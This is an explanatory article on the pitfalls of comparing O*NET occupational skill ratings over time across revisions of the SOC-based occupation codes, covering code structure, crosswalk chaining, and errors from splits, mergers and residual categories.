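# Comparing O*NET skill data over time across revisions of the occupation codes

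## What O*NET measures and how its occupation codes work

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of what occupations involve and what they require of workers. It holds ratings of skills, knowledge, working conditions and other characteristics for about 900 occupations, and anyone can download it. The National Center for O*NET Development, which builds the database for the department, publishes new numbered releases every year and keeps past ones in an archive. The first came out in 1998, so the series is long enough for researchers to study how work has changed by comparing releases.

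An occupation's O*NET rating can change even if the work does not. O*NET gives each rated occupation a Job Zone, a grade for how much education, experience and training the work needs. Computer systems analysts (code 15-1211.00) were in Job Zone 3 in release 30.2, from February 2026, and in Job Zone 4 in release 30.3, three months later. The two files alone don't show whether the job became more demanding, the code came to cover different jobs, or the people who assign Job Zones changed their method or their judgment. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, the grade changed after an evaluation of the data behind it, so the work itself may not have changed. O*NET's *What's New?* also records that release 30.2 introduced a scheme with four Job Zones instead of five, which gave 325 occupations updated grades. Over ten or fifteen years, all three kinds of change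 can affect the same code.

### What the database rates

O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government reference work first published in 1939. The dictionary's 1991 version described more than 12,000 occupational titles. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), two expert panels, in 1980 and 1993, thought collecting data on so many titles was too slow and expensive, and recommended grouping jobs into far fewer categories. An O*NET occupation is therefore a group of jobs. Release 31.0, published in August 2026, links about 54,000 job titles to 1,016 occupations. Each rating is an average across the jobs in an occupation, and the National Research Council warned that averages over very different jobs "may be misleading or cannot be interpreted."

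The plan of what to measure is the content model. For most of O*NET's history it had six domains, among them O*NET's "worker characteristics" (such as abilities) and "worker requirements" (such as skills and knowledge). In May 2026 the Center regrouped everything under three headings: Worker, Job and Market. Many files and columns have new names as a result, which is a nuisance for anyone joining old releases to new ones. The main groups of descriptors, the single items on which O*NET rates occupations, are still recognizable:

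| Group | What a descriptor is | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | A proficiency that people develop through training or experience | Programming | 35 |
| Abilities | A more lasting capacity of the person | Manual Dexterity | 52 |
| Knowledge | A subject area | Law and Government | 33 |
| Work activities | A general kind of activity, common to many occupations | Getting Information | 41 |
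| Work context | A physical or social condition of the work | Time spent sitting | 57 |
| Tasks | A statement of one thing that people in a particular occupation do | Varies by occupation | About 18,800 in all |

Every group in the table except tasks applies the same descriptors to every occupation, so a researcher can compare a nurse and a welder on the same Manual Dexterity scale. Task statements are written for a specific occupation. To compare tasks across occupations, researchers need a common vocabulary, such as the roughly 2,000 "detailed work activities" to which O*NET links the tasks.

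*O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills* (Burgoyne and Reeder, 2023) lists three sources of ratings: job holders, occupational experts (people who know an occupation well) and trained occupational analysts. Surveys of job holders and experts supply most of the ratings of tasks, work activities, knowledge and work context. Analysts rate skills and abilities. Job holders are thought to know their daily work best, while analysts are thought to understand abstract terms such as "Systems Evaluation" better. Some job holders might also inflate their answers, for instance to influence decisions about pay. Eight analysts rate each occupation, using information about it that the program provides. A skill rating in a current release is therefore an informed outside judgment about an occupation and is not based on tests of workers.

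### Importance and level

For skills, abilities, knowledge and work activities, O*NET reports two numbers per descriptor, importance and level. Importance is how much the descriptor matters to performing the job, on a scale from 1 to 5. Level is how much of it the job needs, on a scale from 0 to 7. In the job holders' questionnaire in *1205-0421 O*NET Justification Appendices*, a Labor Department filing, the importance question comes first, with answers from "Not Important" to "Extremely Important." Anyone who answers "Not Important" skips the level question.

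The two scales often move together, which makes it tempting to treat them as one. Chief executives and general and operations managers show why that is a mistake. These are the mean ratings that eight analysts gave each occupation, from the appendix to *O*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Skills*:

| Skill | Chief executives: importance | Chief executives: level | General and operations managers: importance | General and operations managers: level |
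|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment and Decision Making | 4.75 | 5.38 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| Reading Comprehension | 4.13 | 4.63 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Monitoring | 4.00 | 5.25 | 4.00 | 4.13 |
| Programming | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Installation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Monitoring, which means keeping track of how people and organizations perform, is equally important in both occupations, but chief executives need it at a level more than one point higher. A study that used only importance ratings would find no difference between the two occupations on this skill.

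The importance and level scales are linked at the low end. All eight analysts rated Installation as unimportant for chief executives, and its level is 0. O*NET flags a skill's level as "not relevant" when at least six of the eight give its importance the lowest score, which is 1. Programming is rated slightly higher. Its mean importance of 1.75, with the spread reported in the appendix, means that two analysts answered 1 and six answered 2. The two who answered 1 were evidently counted as zeros in the average level. If they had answered 2 and chosen a level of 1, the mean level would have risen from 1.00 to 1.25 with no change in what chief executives do. Small shifts in level can arise this way for skills that are marginal to an occupation.

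Each row in the database holds one rating, with its occupation code, descriptor, scale ("IM" for importance, "LV" for level), value, number of raters, standard error, date and source. Researchers who use only the value lose information about its precision, date and source. For example, the *O*NET Data Dictionary 30.3* (National Center for O*NET Development, 2026) lists a value of 2.47 for the level of Law and Government knowledge that medical laboratory technologists need. That value comes from 28 job holders and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.57 to 3.38. A half-point difference between two such ratings would be weak evidence of a real change.

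Release 31.0 added or updated skill ratings for 157 occupations and left the ratings for about 750 others unchanged. Each release contains ratings of different ages, so two releases a year apart will agree on most occupations because nobody has rated them again.

### How to read an occupation code

O*NET's occupation list builds on the Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC, the list that all federal statistical agencies use when they collect data on occupations. An SOC code has six digits, and the digits form a hierarchy. O*NET's *Occupational Listings* shows the branch that leads to chief executives:

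| Level | Code | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 11-0000 | Management Occupations |
| Minor group | 11-1000 | Top Executives |
| Broad occupation | 11-1010 | Chief Executives |
| Detailed occupation | 11-1011 | Chief Executives |
| O*NET subdivision | 11-1011.03 | Chief Sustainability Officers |

In a six-digit SOC code, the first two digits identify the major group, the third the minor group, the fourth and fifth the broad occupation, and the sixth the detailed occupation. Federal rules let agencies add a decimal point and more digits for finer detail. O*NET adds two digits, making the eight-digit O*NET-SOC code. The ending .00 marks the SOC occupation itself, so 11-1011.00 is chief executives. Any other ending marks a subdivision that O*NET has created, such as 11-1011.03, chief sustainability officers. The endings don't show how many subdivisions an occupation has, since the current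 list has no 11-1011.01 or 11-1011.02.

Cutting the last two digits off an O*NET code makes it easy to join O*NET to other federal data, and many researchers do this. But O*NET rates chief sustainability officers separately from chief executives, whereas a federal employment figure for 11-1011 covers both. After the cut, two sets of ratings share one code, and researchers have to decide how to combine them.

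Many subdivisions come from the Center's search for "new and emerging" occupations. Changes in technology, law or business practice have created these kinds of work, and the SOC does not yet list them separately. The Center takes suggestions from users, gathers evidence on each candidate and asks the Labor Department for approval before it collects data. The SOC is stricter, adding a detailed occupation only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Census Bureau can collect and report data on it. According to the National Research Council, the committee that prepared the 2010 SOC turned down many of the occupations that the Center and the department proposed. O*NET therefore tends to be most detailed where there are no official figures on how many people do the work.

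Subdivisions can also disappear. In O*NET's 2006 list, accountants had the code 13-2011.01 and auditors 13-2011.02, with separate descriptions. In the current list, as O*NET OnLine's *See All Occupations* shows, 13-2011.00 is a single occupation called "Accountants and Auditors." The code 13-2011.01 is gone from current releases, and any rating for 13-2011.00 now covers accountants and auditors together rather than accountants alone.

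### Residual occupations and titles without ratings

The SOC must classify every job in the economy, including jobs too rare or too new to have their own code. These go into residual occupations, whose titles usually end in "all other," as in "managers, all other." The workers in a residual occupation are grouped together mostly because they did not fit anywhere else. When a later revision gives some of these jobs their own codes, the residual occupation shrinks and its mix of jobs changes, even if its title stays the same.

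O*NET does not rate residual ("all other") occupations as a whole, but it does rate some of their subdivisions. For example, financial quantitative analysts and fraud examiners both fall under "financial specialists, all other" (13-2099). O*NET's analysts rated the importance of Mathematics at 4.38 and its level at 5.00 for quantitative analysts, compared with 3.00 and 2.88 for fraud examiners. A single rating for 13-2099 would probably not describe both occupations well.

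Military occupations have no ratings either, because the Center and the Labor Department decided that the armed services were the better source. In older lists, some ordinary SOC occupations also have no ratings of their own, and only their subdivisions are rated. In the 2009 list, for example, nuclear technicians (19-4051) had no ratings, but nuclear equipment operation technicians (19-4051.01) and nuclear monitoring technicians (19-4051.02) did. A program that searches such a release for codes ending in .00 will report nuclear technicians as missing.

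O*NET classes 923 of the 1,016 titles in its current list as "data-level," meaning that it collects data on those occupations. The file sizes in release 31.0 imply that 910 occupations have skill ratings.

### No employment counts, and only chosen occupations

O*NET's downloadable database contains no employment counts. The employment totals and projections on the occupation pages of its websites come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The database can therefore show that an occupation's rating for Programming went up, but not whether the average American worker does more programming. To measure that, researchers need to weight each occupation by its employment, usually with data from the bureau's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers.

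O*NET and the federal employment survey do not cover the same set of occupations, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that the existing crosswalks, the tables that link one set of codes to another, do not explain how to combine data where occupations do not match one to one. This is a problem when a six-digit occupation has subdivisions. If the subdivisions have ratings *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and employment shares *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the occupation's average rating is *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … O*NET supplies the ratings, but the federal survey supplies employment only for the six-digit total, so the shares are missing.

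If "financial specialists, all other" held only quantitative analysts and fraud examiners in equal shares, the importance of Mathematics would be 3.69. If nine in ten were fraud examiners, it would be 3.14. This difference comes entirely from the assumed shares, and it is as large as many of the changes that researchers hope to detect. Georgia's career information service, for example, had to merge O*NET's separate descriptions of accountants and auditors back into one so that it could attach federal wage and employment figures.

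Comparisons over time also depend on which occupations O*NET rates, since it does not rate all of them. Changes in the work of people in unrated residual occupations cannot appear in the ratings. The program chooses which occupations to rate based on the needs of its users, who include career counselors and state workforce offices. The new occupations in the 2009 list came from 17 industry clusters that the Labor Department considered "in-demand," and the list had 37 subdivisions in health care alone. A simple average across O*NET's occupations gives each of those subdivisions the same weight as retail salespersons, so adding a few dozen specialized health occupations changes the average even when no one's job has changed.

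## What changed in the occupation lists between 2000 and 2019

In 1999 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets federal statistical standards, told every agency that collects data on occupations to use the SOC. O*NET switched to SOC codes in 2000 and has revised its occupation list four times since. Two of the revisions followed a new SOC, and O*NET made the other two, in 2006 and 2009, independently. The counts below come from O*NET's history of its lists and, for 2000, from the National Research Council.

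| List | First used | Releases | Titles | Data-level titles | Reason for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET-SOC 2000 | 2000 | 3.0 to 9.0 | 1,165 | – | Federal agencies had to use the SOC |
| O*NET-SOC 2006 | June 2006 | 10.0 to 13.0 | 949 | 812 | Remove overlaps and move closer to the SOC |
| O*NET-SOC 2009 | June 2009 | 14.0 to 15.0 | 1,102 | 965 | Add 153 new and emerging occupations |
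| O*NET-SOC 2010 | February 2011 | 15.1 to 25.0 | 1,110 | – | Follow the 2010 SOC |
| O*NET-SOC 2019 | November 2020 | 25.1 to the present | 1,016 | 923 | Follow the 2018 SOC |

O*NET's written history gives no count of data-level titles for the lists with a dash.

The 2000 list still contained many narrow occupations from O*NET's first database, which predated the SOC codes. In 2006 the National Center for O*NET Development cut the list from 1,165 titles to 949, leaving only 128 without a direct SOC counterpart. The Center wanted to make job holders easier to find for surveys and the ratings easier to link to other federal data. Any comparison that starts before June 2006 and ends after it spans this cut, the largest net change in the series.

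The 2009 revision instead enlarged the list. The numbers of titles, data-level titles and subdivisions of SOC occupations (the last from 126 to 279) each rose by exactly 153, so the Center seems to have added occupations without dropping any. Almost every title in release 13.0 should therefore have a match in release 14.0.

The three earliest lists all follow the 2000 SOC, so "SOC 2000-based O*NET data" can mean any of them. Three revisions of the O*NET list separate release 5.0 (2003) from release 20.0 (2015), and only one of them came from a change in the SOC.

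### How the SOC changes

The Office of Management and Budget decides what goes into the SOC, advised by a committee of federal agencies chaired by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cosca and Emmel (2010), who were bureau economists on the team that coordinated the 2010 revision, describe the process in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification system for 2010*. The committee began work in 2005 and asked for public comments in May 2006. Six working groups then reviewed the occupations and the comments. The committee published its recommendations in May 2008 and received 1,205 more comments, and the final decisions came out in January 2009.

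The committee classifies jobs mainly by the work people do, and it requires that federal surveys be able to measure an occupation. These rules keep some recognizable occupations off the list. For example, the committee received 284 comments about clinical nurse specialists but decided that their tasks were too similar to those of other registered nurses, even though their education is different. It accepted that optical engineering was an emerging occupation but left it out because surveys could not yet collect reliable data on it. Genetic counselors got a code despite their small numbers because they work in only a few industries and are easier for surveys to find.

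Changes in the nature or organization of work can't fully explain the splits and mergers of 2010, although Cosca and Emmel attribute them to such changes. In May 2008 the committee proposed to count community health workers as health educators. After receiving 378 comments on the subject, it gave them a separate code in the final version eight months later. The work of community health workers presumably did not change much in that time. The year in which an occupation first gets an SOC code is therefore a poor estimate of when the work became distinct.

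### How much the 2010 revision changed

The Office of Management and Budget's *2010 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2009), the notice of final decisions, reports a net gain of 19 detailed occupations, 12 broad occupations and one minor group. The new SOC had 840 detailed occupations, 461 broad occupations, 97 minor groups and, as before, 23 major groups.

Those net figures make the revision look smaller than it was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Errata Sheet* (2011), which corrects the first printing of the 2010 SOC manual, has the best counts of what happened to individual occupations:

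| Change since the 2000 SOC | Detailed occupations in the 2010 SOC | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 359 | 43% |
| New title only | 21 | 3% |
| New code, same definition | 7 | 1% |
| Edited definition, same coverage | 392 | 47% |
| Changed coverage | 61 | 7% |

More than half of the occupations changed in some way, but only 61 came to cover a different set of jobs. Those 61 were larger than average. Cosca and Emmel estimate that together they accounted for about 12.4 million jobs, or 9.5% of the total in the federal employer survey of May 2009.

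The seven occupations with a new code and the same definition account for only some of the codes that changed. The Office of Management and Budget's preliminary crosswalk has more than twenty cases in which one old code became one new code. Computer programmers, for instance, went from 15-1021 to 15-1131. Most of these occupations must also have had their definitions edited, which puts them among the 392.

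The changes in coverage were concentrated in health care and information technology, fields that interest people who study technology. Of the 24 occupations that the committee newly separated out, nine were in health care and six in information technology. The SOC had two detailed computer occupations in 1980, ten in 2000 and 13 in 2010. A researcher studying how computer work changed between 2005 and 2015 will find more codes that changed than one studying roofing.

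### Which changes break a comparison

Each kind of change has a real example in the move from the 2000 SOC to the 2010 SOC:

| Kind of change | 2000 SOC | 2010 SOC | Same jobs covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding only | 45-1012 Farm labor contractors | 13-1074 Farm labor contractors | Yes |
| Edited definition | 29-9091 Athletic trainers | 29-9091 Athletic trainers | Yes |
| Split | 29-1111 Registered nurses | 29-1141 Registered nurses; 29-1151 Nurse anesthetists; 29-1161 Nurse midwives; 29-1171 Nurse practitioners | No |
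| Merger | 11-9012 Farmers and ranchers; 11-9011 Managers of farms, ranches and other agricultural operations | 11-9013 Farmers, ranchers, and other agricultural managers | Only if the two old codes are combined |
| Movement out of a residual occupation | 31-9099 Healthcare support workers, all other | 31-9097 Phlebotomists; 31-9099 Healthcare support workers, all other | No |
| Same code and title, different content | 27-3031 Public relations specialists | 27-3031 Public relations specialists | No |

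Some occupations received a new code with no change in what they cover. The committee moved farm labor contractors, who recruit and supervise seasonal farm workers, from farming, fishing and forestry to business and financial operations because it thought their work was closer to human resources than to farming. Their ratings remain comparable if the researcher links the old and new codes, but the move affects averages for both major groups. Eight detailed occupations changed major group in 2010, including flight attendants, who went from personal care and service to transportation.

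The committee edited some definitions without regarding the edits as changes in coverage. For example, it replaced "athletes" with "individuals" in the definition of athletic trainers, because people who are not serious athletes use trainers too. Some edits were extensive, and the committee completely rewrote the definition of massage therapists. O*NET's analysts rate skills from written information about an occupation, so a new description could shift a rating a little even when the jobs are the same. Small changes in ratings therefore call for caution, but this does not justify discarding nearly 400 occupations.

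Some occupation codes were split. The 2010 code for registered nurses has the same title as the old one but covers fewer people, because nurse anesthetists, nurse midwives and nurse practitioners now have their own codes. Matching by title would therefore pair two different groups. Suppose one-tenth of the old group needed a skill at level 5 and the rest needed it at level 4, for an average of 4.1. If the new codes removed exactly that tenth, the average for registered nurses would fall to 4.0 even though no nurse's work had changed.

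Mergers are easier to deal with because a researcher can combine the old occupations to match the new one, but this loses detail. For example, after 2010 the SOC no longer separates farmers and ranchers from the managers of farms and ranches. Combining the ratings also requires weights, which O*NET does not supply.

**Residual occupations.** In the 2000 SOC, phlebotomists, who draw blood, were among the "all other" healthcare support workers. Their new code has no predecessor in the 2000 SOC, and the residual code they left is not comparable either. In the Office of Management and Budget's crosswalk, workers moved from residual occupations to named ones, but no occupation named in 2000 became part of a residual one.

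O*NET sometimes has earlier ratings for an occupation that is new to the SOC. According to the National Research Council, ten of the new occupations in the 2010 SOC were already on O*NET's 2009 list as subdivisions, or resembled subdivisions on its 2006 list. Ratings for those ten may therefore be comparable across the 2010 change in the SOC.

Some occupations kept their codes in 2010 but no longer covered the same workers. Public relations specialists also kept their title, but the new SOC moved event planners and workers who did market research or marketing to other occupations. The manual's first printing left public relations specialists off the list of occupations with changed coverage, and the bureau added them in March 2011. Security guards (33-9032) lost the transportation security screeners. Paralegals and legal assistants (23-2011) gained the law clerks who work for lawyers.

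A researcher who joins two releases on the raw code will therefore drop farm labor contractors, even though they are comparable across the two releases, and keep public relations specialists, even though they are not. The second error is harder to notice because, unlike the first, it leaves no gap in the data.

Some changes combine several of these types. The old occupation of network systems and data communications analysts (15-1081) was split among five 2010 occupations. Information security analysts, web developers and computer network support specialists came entirely from it. Computer network architects came partly from it and partly from computer systems analysts, and the rest joined the existing network and computer systems administrators. No single 2010 code continues the old one, so researchers who join the tables between versions have to decide how many of these occupations to combine.

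### The 2019 list and the 86% estimate

The 2018 SOC has 867 detailed occupations, 459 broad occupations and 98 minor groups. That is 27 more detailed occupations, two fewer broad occupations and one more minor group than in 2010. The rules now include a principle that was not among the nine in 2010, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics words as "time series continuity is maintained to the extent possible."

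O*NET's list became less detailed while the SOC became more detailed, falling from 1,110 titles to 1,016. O*NET added 63 titles, according to its report on the change, quoted in Job Market Monitor's *Tools & Tips* (2019). Of these, 51 were occupations at the SOC level and 12 were new subdivisions, four of them in cybersecurity. Since the list still ended up 94 titles shorter, 157 must have been removed. According to the report, 120 of those were subdivisions that O*NET merged into SOC-level occupations or that the new SOC affected in some other way. Green and Allen (2020), in *O*NET-SOC 2019 Taxonomy Development*, call the products of such mergers "rolled-up" occupations and the products of splits "split-out" occupations. The number of O*NET titles below the SOC level fell from 270 to 149.

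Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* that 86% of O*NET occupations were unchanged between 2018 and 2022, compared with 96% for the European Union's classification of occupations and skills. They count an occupation as unchanged if the major updates made no more than minor or purely technical edits to it, such as corrected labels. Their study is of job advertisements by Chinese companies, and it uses O*NET to define what each occupation normally requires.

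The definition does not specify how large an edit has to be to count. O*NET's totals suggest that the 86% estimate is the share of old occupations that survived on the new list. If 157 of the 1,110 titles on the 2010 list left, then 953 stayed, which is also 86%, though the match could be a coincidence. An estimate calculated this way would treat public relations specialists as unchanged, because the occupation kept its code even though it lost some of its workers. The estimate is also a share of occupations, not of workers.

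Chen and colleagues describe 2018 to 2022 as a period between major revisions of the classifications they use. For O*NET this is wrong, because the first release they compare, 22.3, came before the switch to the 2019 list and the second, 27.0, came after it. They do recognize that an occupation's content can change while its title stays the same. Only about 54% of the occupations they could match one to one between those releases had exactly the same tasks in both. The 86% figure is a rough guide to how many occupations a researcher can follow across the 2019 revision, but it does not show that 86% of occupations involve the same work as before.

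### The delay before O*NET adopts a new SOC

The year in the name of an SOC version is the first year for which federal agencies may use it in their statistics. O*NET and the employer survey both take longer:

| Step | 2010 SOC | 2018 SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | January 2009 | November 2017 |
| First year of use in federal statistics | 2010 | 2018 |
| First O*NET release | 15.1, February 2011 | 25.1, November 2020 |
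| Employer survey completes its switch | May 2012 estimates | May 2021 estimates |

O*NET adopted the 2010 SOC about two years after the final decision on that revision, and the 2018 SOC almost exactly three years after its final decision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC Implementation Schedule* gave dates for most federal programs but listed O*NET as "TBD". O*NET data downloaded in 2018, 2019 or most of 2020 still used codes based on the 2010 SOC.

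Calendar years are a poor guide to which list a study used. "O*NET 2020" could mean release 25.0, which uses the 2010 list, or release 25.1, which uses the 2019 list. The names of the lists are not much help either, since the 2019 list follows the 2018 SOC and first appeared in 2020. The release number identifies the list, and if a study does not report it, readers cannot check how the author matched the codes.

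Adopting a new occupation list also does not update the ratings. O*NET release 25.1 contains the data from release 25.0, rearranged under the new codes. A researcher who compares the two releases will see many codes change but learn almost nothing about changes in work.

The employer survey is slower to adopt new codes because it pools several years of responses, and during each transition it publishes some temporary combined codes. Watson (2013) explains in *Implementing the 2010 Standard Occupational Classification in the Occupational Employment Statistics* that the survey first published figures for nurse practitioners, web developers and fundraisers in March 2013. O*NET had moved to the 2010 SOC two years earlier, so during the gap researchers had no counts from this survey to weight O*NET's ratings for those occupations. The federal household survey switched in January 2011. The bureau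 warns on its page *Occupational and industry classification systems used in the Current Population Survey* that the household survey's occupation data from then on are "not strictly comparable with earlier years."

### The 2028 revision

Federal agencies are due to start using the next SOC in 2028. In June 2024, the Office of Management and Budget asked for comments, including on whether to add occupations for care workers and change the one for public safety telecommunicators. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the committee was to send its recommendations to the office by the end of 2025. But in April 2026, the bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* described the committee as still reviewing comments and doing its own research. The bureau had set no date for publishing the recommendations, but it planned to announce the final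 list of occupations in 2027.

If O*NET again takes two to three years after the final decision to adopt the new codes, its first release with them would come out in 2029 or 2030. Until then, new releases will probably keep following the 2018 SOC, so releases from 25.1 onward are much easier to compare with each other than with earlier ones.

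## Linking old and new codes with chained crosswalks or fixed occupation groups

Ratings from O*NET in 2005 and 2019 are separated by three revisions of the occupation list, and no official table spans all three. O*NET publishes crosswalks only between consecutive lists: 2000 to 2006, 2006 to 2009, 2009 to 2010, and 2010 to 2019. To compare ratings across several revisions, researchers can join these tables end to end into a chained crosswalk, or sort the codes from every list into fixed groups that cover the same jobs throughout.

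A chained crosswalk keeps more occupations separate than fixed groups do, but some of its links pair occupations that share only some of their jobs. Fixed groups prevent those mismatches but lose detail that a study may need.

### Joining the tables

Each row of a crosswalk contains one old code and one new code. An occupation that split has several rows with the same old code, and occupations that merged have several rows with the same new code. To link the 2000 list to the 2010 list, a researcher does the following:

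1. Join the 2000–2006 table to the 2006–2009 table wherever both contain the same 2006 code.
2. Join the result to the 2009–2010 table wherever both contain the same 2009 code.
3. Drop the 2006 and 2009 columns and delete any duplicate rows.
4. Attach the old ratings to the 2000 codes and the new ratings to the 2010 codes.

Researchers should add the ratings after chaining the crosswalks. Every O*NET occupation list contains titles without ratings, and removing those titles first may delete an intermediate code that connects two rated occupations. Checking the finished chain against the complete lists, which anyone can download from O*NET's *Machine-Readable Occupation Taxonomies*, also helps identify missing codes.

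Funeral directors are a simple case that still causes trouble:

| List | Code | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11-9061.00 | Funeral directors |
| 2006 | 11-9061.00 | Funeral directors |
| 2009 | 11-9061.00 | Funeral directors |
| 2010 | 11-9061.00 | Funeral service managers |
| 2010 | 39-4031.00 | Morticians, undertakers, and funeral directors |

The code stays the same in the first two steps, because the 2000, 2006 and 2009 lists all follow the 2000 SOC. The 2010 SOC then split funeral directors into two occupations, so the chain ends with two rows. A join on the raw code would return only funeral service managers, which kept the old code, and would miss the occupation that still has "funeral directors" in its title.

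*Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues, 2024) lists a required education of 5.71 for one successor, funeral service managers, and 4.81 for the other, morticians, undertakers and funeral directors. On O*NET's education scale, an associate's degree is 5 and a bachelor's degree is 6, so the choice of successor changes the result by almost a full category.

The federal crosswalk between the 2000 and 2010 SOC uses asterisks to mark such cases. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Explanatory note on the crosswalk from the 2000 SOC* (2010), one asterisk after an old title means that the occupation split, and two asterisks after a new title mean that several old occupations contributed to it. A row with no asterisks is a one-to-one match. A row with both kinds is the hardest to handle, because the new occupation contains only part of the old one and also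 includes jobs from other old occupations. The old title for funeral directors has one asterisk, but neither successor has two, so the two new occupations together cover exactly the jobs of the old one.

Because the first three O*NET lists are all based on the 2000 SOC, a researcher who does not need O*NET's subdivisions can combine them into six-digit occupations and then use the federal table to go from the 2000 SOC to the 2010 SOC in one step. This avoids two joins and any errors they contain.

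Some studies need a longer chain. The Institute for Structural Research's *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016) maps O*NET data through the 2000, 2006, 2009 and 2010 lists, shortens the codes to six digits, and then maps them to ISCO, the international classification used in European labor surveys. Its sources for the 1988 version of ISCO include one table that maps the 2010 SOC back to the 2000 SOC and another that maps the 2000 SOC to ISCO. Data that started on the 2000 list can therefore be converted to 2010 codes and back again, and may not end up in their original occupation.

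### The same chain as a matrix product

The joins are equivalent to multiplying matrices. Let *M*₁ have one row for each 2000 code and one column for each 2006 code, with a 1 where the crosswalk links the two codes and a 0 everywhere else. Let *M*₂ do the same for 2006 and 2009, and *M*₃ for 2009 and 2010. The chain is then

*P* = *M*₁*M*₂*M*₃

Each entry of *P* is the number of paths from a 2000 code to a 2010 code. Replacing every positive entry with 1 gives the same pairs of codes as the joins with duplicates removed.

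A two-step example shows the main weakness of a chain. Occupation A splits into B and C. In the next revision, C merges with another occupation, D, to form E, while B stays as it is. The matrices are:

```
      B  C  D          B  E          B  E
A  [  1  1  0  ]   B [ 1  0 ]    A [ 1  1 ]
D  [  0  0  1  ] × C [ 0  1 ]  = D [ 0  1 ]
                   D [ 0  1 ]
```

The chain links both A and D to E, although E is a different occupation from both. Suppose A has 100 jobs, of which 20 go to C, and D has 20 jobs. E then has 40 jobs, half from A and half from D. If every job in A needs a given skill at level 3 and every job in D needs it at level 5, the average for E is 4. A researcher would find a one-point rise in the requirement when comparing A with E and a one-point fall when comparing D with E, even though none of the 120 jobs has changed.

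Joining the tables more carefully won't fix this, because both links are correct. Some of A's jobs and all of D's ended up in E. The error comes from treating linked occupations as the same occupation.

### A crosswalk from 2005 to 2019

In a study of how skills depend on one another, Hosseinioun and colleagues built a chain of this kind to examine how occupations' requirements changed between 2005 and 2019 across 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge. Their 2005 data use the 2000 list of codes, and their 2019 data use the 2010 list. They linked a 2000 code to a 2010 code whenever O*NET's consecutive tables connected the two through a 2006 code and a 2009 code.

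The supplement to their paper gives four counts:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Occupations matched in the 2019 skill data | 968 |
| Unique occupations matched in the 2005 skill data | 941 |
| Records in the crosswalk | 1,334 |
| Records for occupations whose SOC codes changed | 362 |

Dividing 362 by 1,334 gives 27%, which may not be the share of occupations that changed codes because the supplement does not state whether the 1,334 records include titles without ratings. The version published with the final paper, *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, repeats the counts without clarifying this.

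The total of 1,334 records could come from chaining either the complete occupation lists or only the rated occupations. The 2000 list had 1,165 titles, rated and unrated. If every title had a successor, a chain over the complete lists would have at least that many records, and splits would add more, so 1,334 is plausible. A chain limited to rated occupations could also reach 1,334 if enough of them split or merged. Without knowing which chain was used, readers can't tell what the 27% is a percentage of.

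The ratio has two further problems. Each record is a link, so an occupation that split into four has four records. Code changes also don't always match content changes, as farm labor contractors and public relations specialists show.

The figure of 968 is also hard to interpret. It is the number of occupations in the study's entire 2019 sample, so read literally, it means every 2019 occupation had a match in 2005. Since the 2005 side has only 941 occupations, at least 27 of the 2019 occupations would have to share a 2005 match with another one. The true number is probably higher. O*NET reports that its 2010 list included 152 occupations from its search for new and emerging work, which began in 2006 according to the National Research Council, so most of them presumably had no code of their own in 2005.

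A chained crosswalk can match an occupation that used to have no code of its own to the broader occupation that contained it. For example, clinical research coordinators are a subdivision of natural sciences managers. In the 2019 data, required education is 6.06 for the coordinators and 8.13 for the managers. If the coordinators' only 2005 match was natural sciences managers, and the managers' rating was also 8.13 then, the coordinators' required education would seem to have fallen by more than two categories, roughly from a master's degree to a bachelor's, only because two different occupations were being compared.

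High match coverage can therefore be a bad sign. It may mean that the lists changed little, or that the chain is linking new occupations to old ones that merely contained them. The counts alone don't distinguish between the two, so a study should also report how many of its matches are one-to-one. (Hosseinioun and colleagues do warn that their data are unbalanced across occupation groups.)

### Other ways a chain can fail

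An ordinary join keeps only the codes that appear in both tables. *reweight_onets*, a 2020 R script that converts older O*NET data to the 2010 list, uses this kind of join at every step, so an occupation whose code is missing from one table disappears without an error message. A join that keeps unmatched rows shows which codes have no match.

A chained crosswalk can lose codes in one direction but not the other. In O*NET's *Taxonomy Services*, every occupation on the 2010 list has at least one successor on the 2019 list, but some occupations on the 2019 list have no predecessor. A researcher who starts from the 2019 codes will therefore lose those occupations at this step. O*NET links every old code "to provide continuity when migrating data," so an old occupation gets a successor even if no new occupation resembles it closely.

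A revision can reuse a code for a different occupation. The code 11-9061.00, for example, means funeral directors in the 2009 list and funeral service managers in the 2010 list. This causes no problem in a chained crosswalk as long as each list has its own column. But a researcher building occupation groups may start by pooling the links from several tables into one file. Each code in that file needs a label showing which list it comes from, or the program will treat the two occupations as one.

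Matching by title as well as code can miss valid links, because titles sometimes change when the occupation doesn't. Code 25-1192.00 is home economics teachers in the 2010 list and family and consumer sciences teachers in the 2019 list, and O*NET links the two one to one.

**Duplicate paths.** If A splits into B and C, and the two later merge into F, the chain links A to F twice. The entry for A and F in *P* is then 2, and the joined table has two identical rows. A researcher who averages the rows without deleting the duplicate will count A twice. This is likely in chains that extend to 2019, because O*NET merged many subdivisions back into SOC-level occupations that year.

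The *reweight_onets* script first carries employment counts backward from the 2010 codes to the older ones, dividing them according to shares. It then carries the old ratings forward and averages them, weighted by employment, wherever codes merge. It does not divide employment in this forward step, so an occupation that splits passes its full employment to each of its successors.

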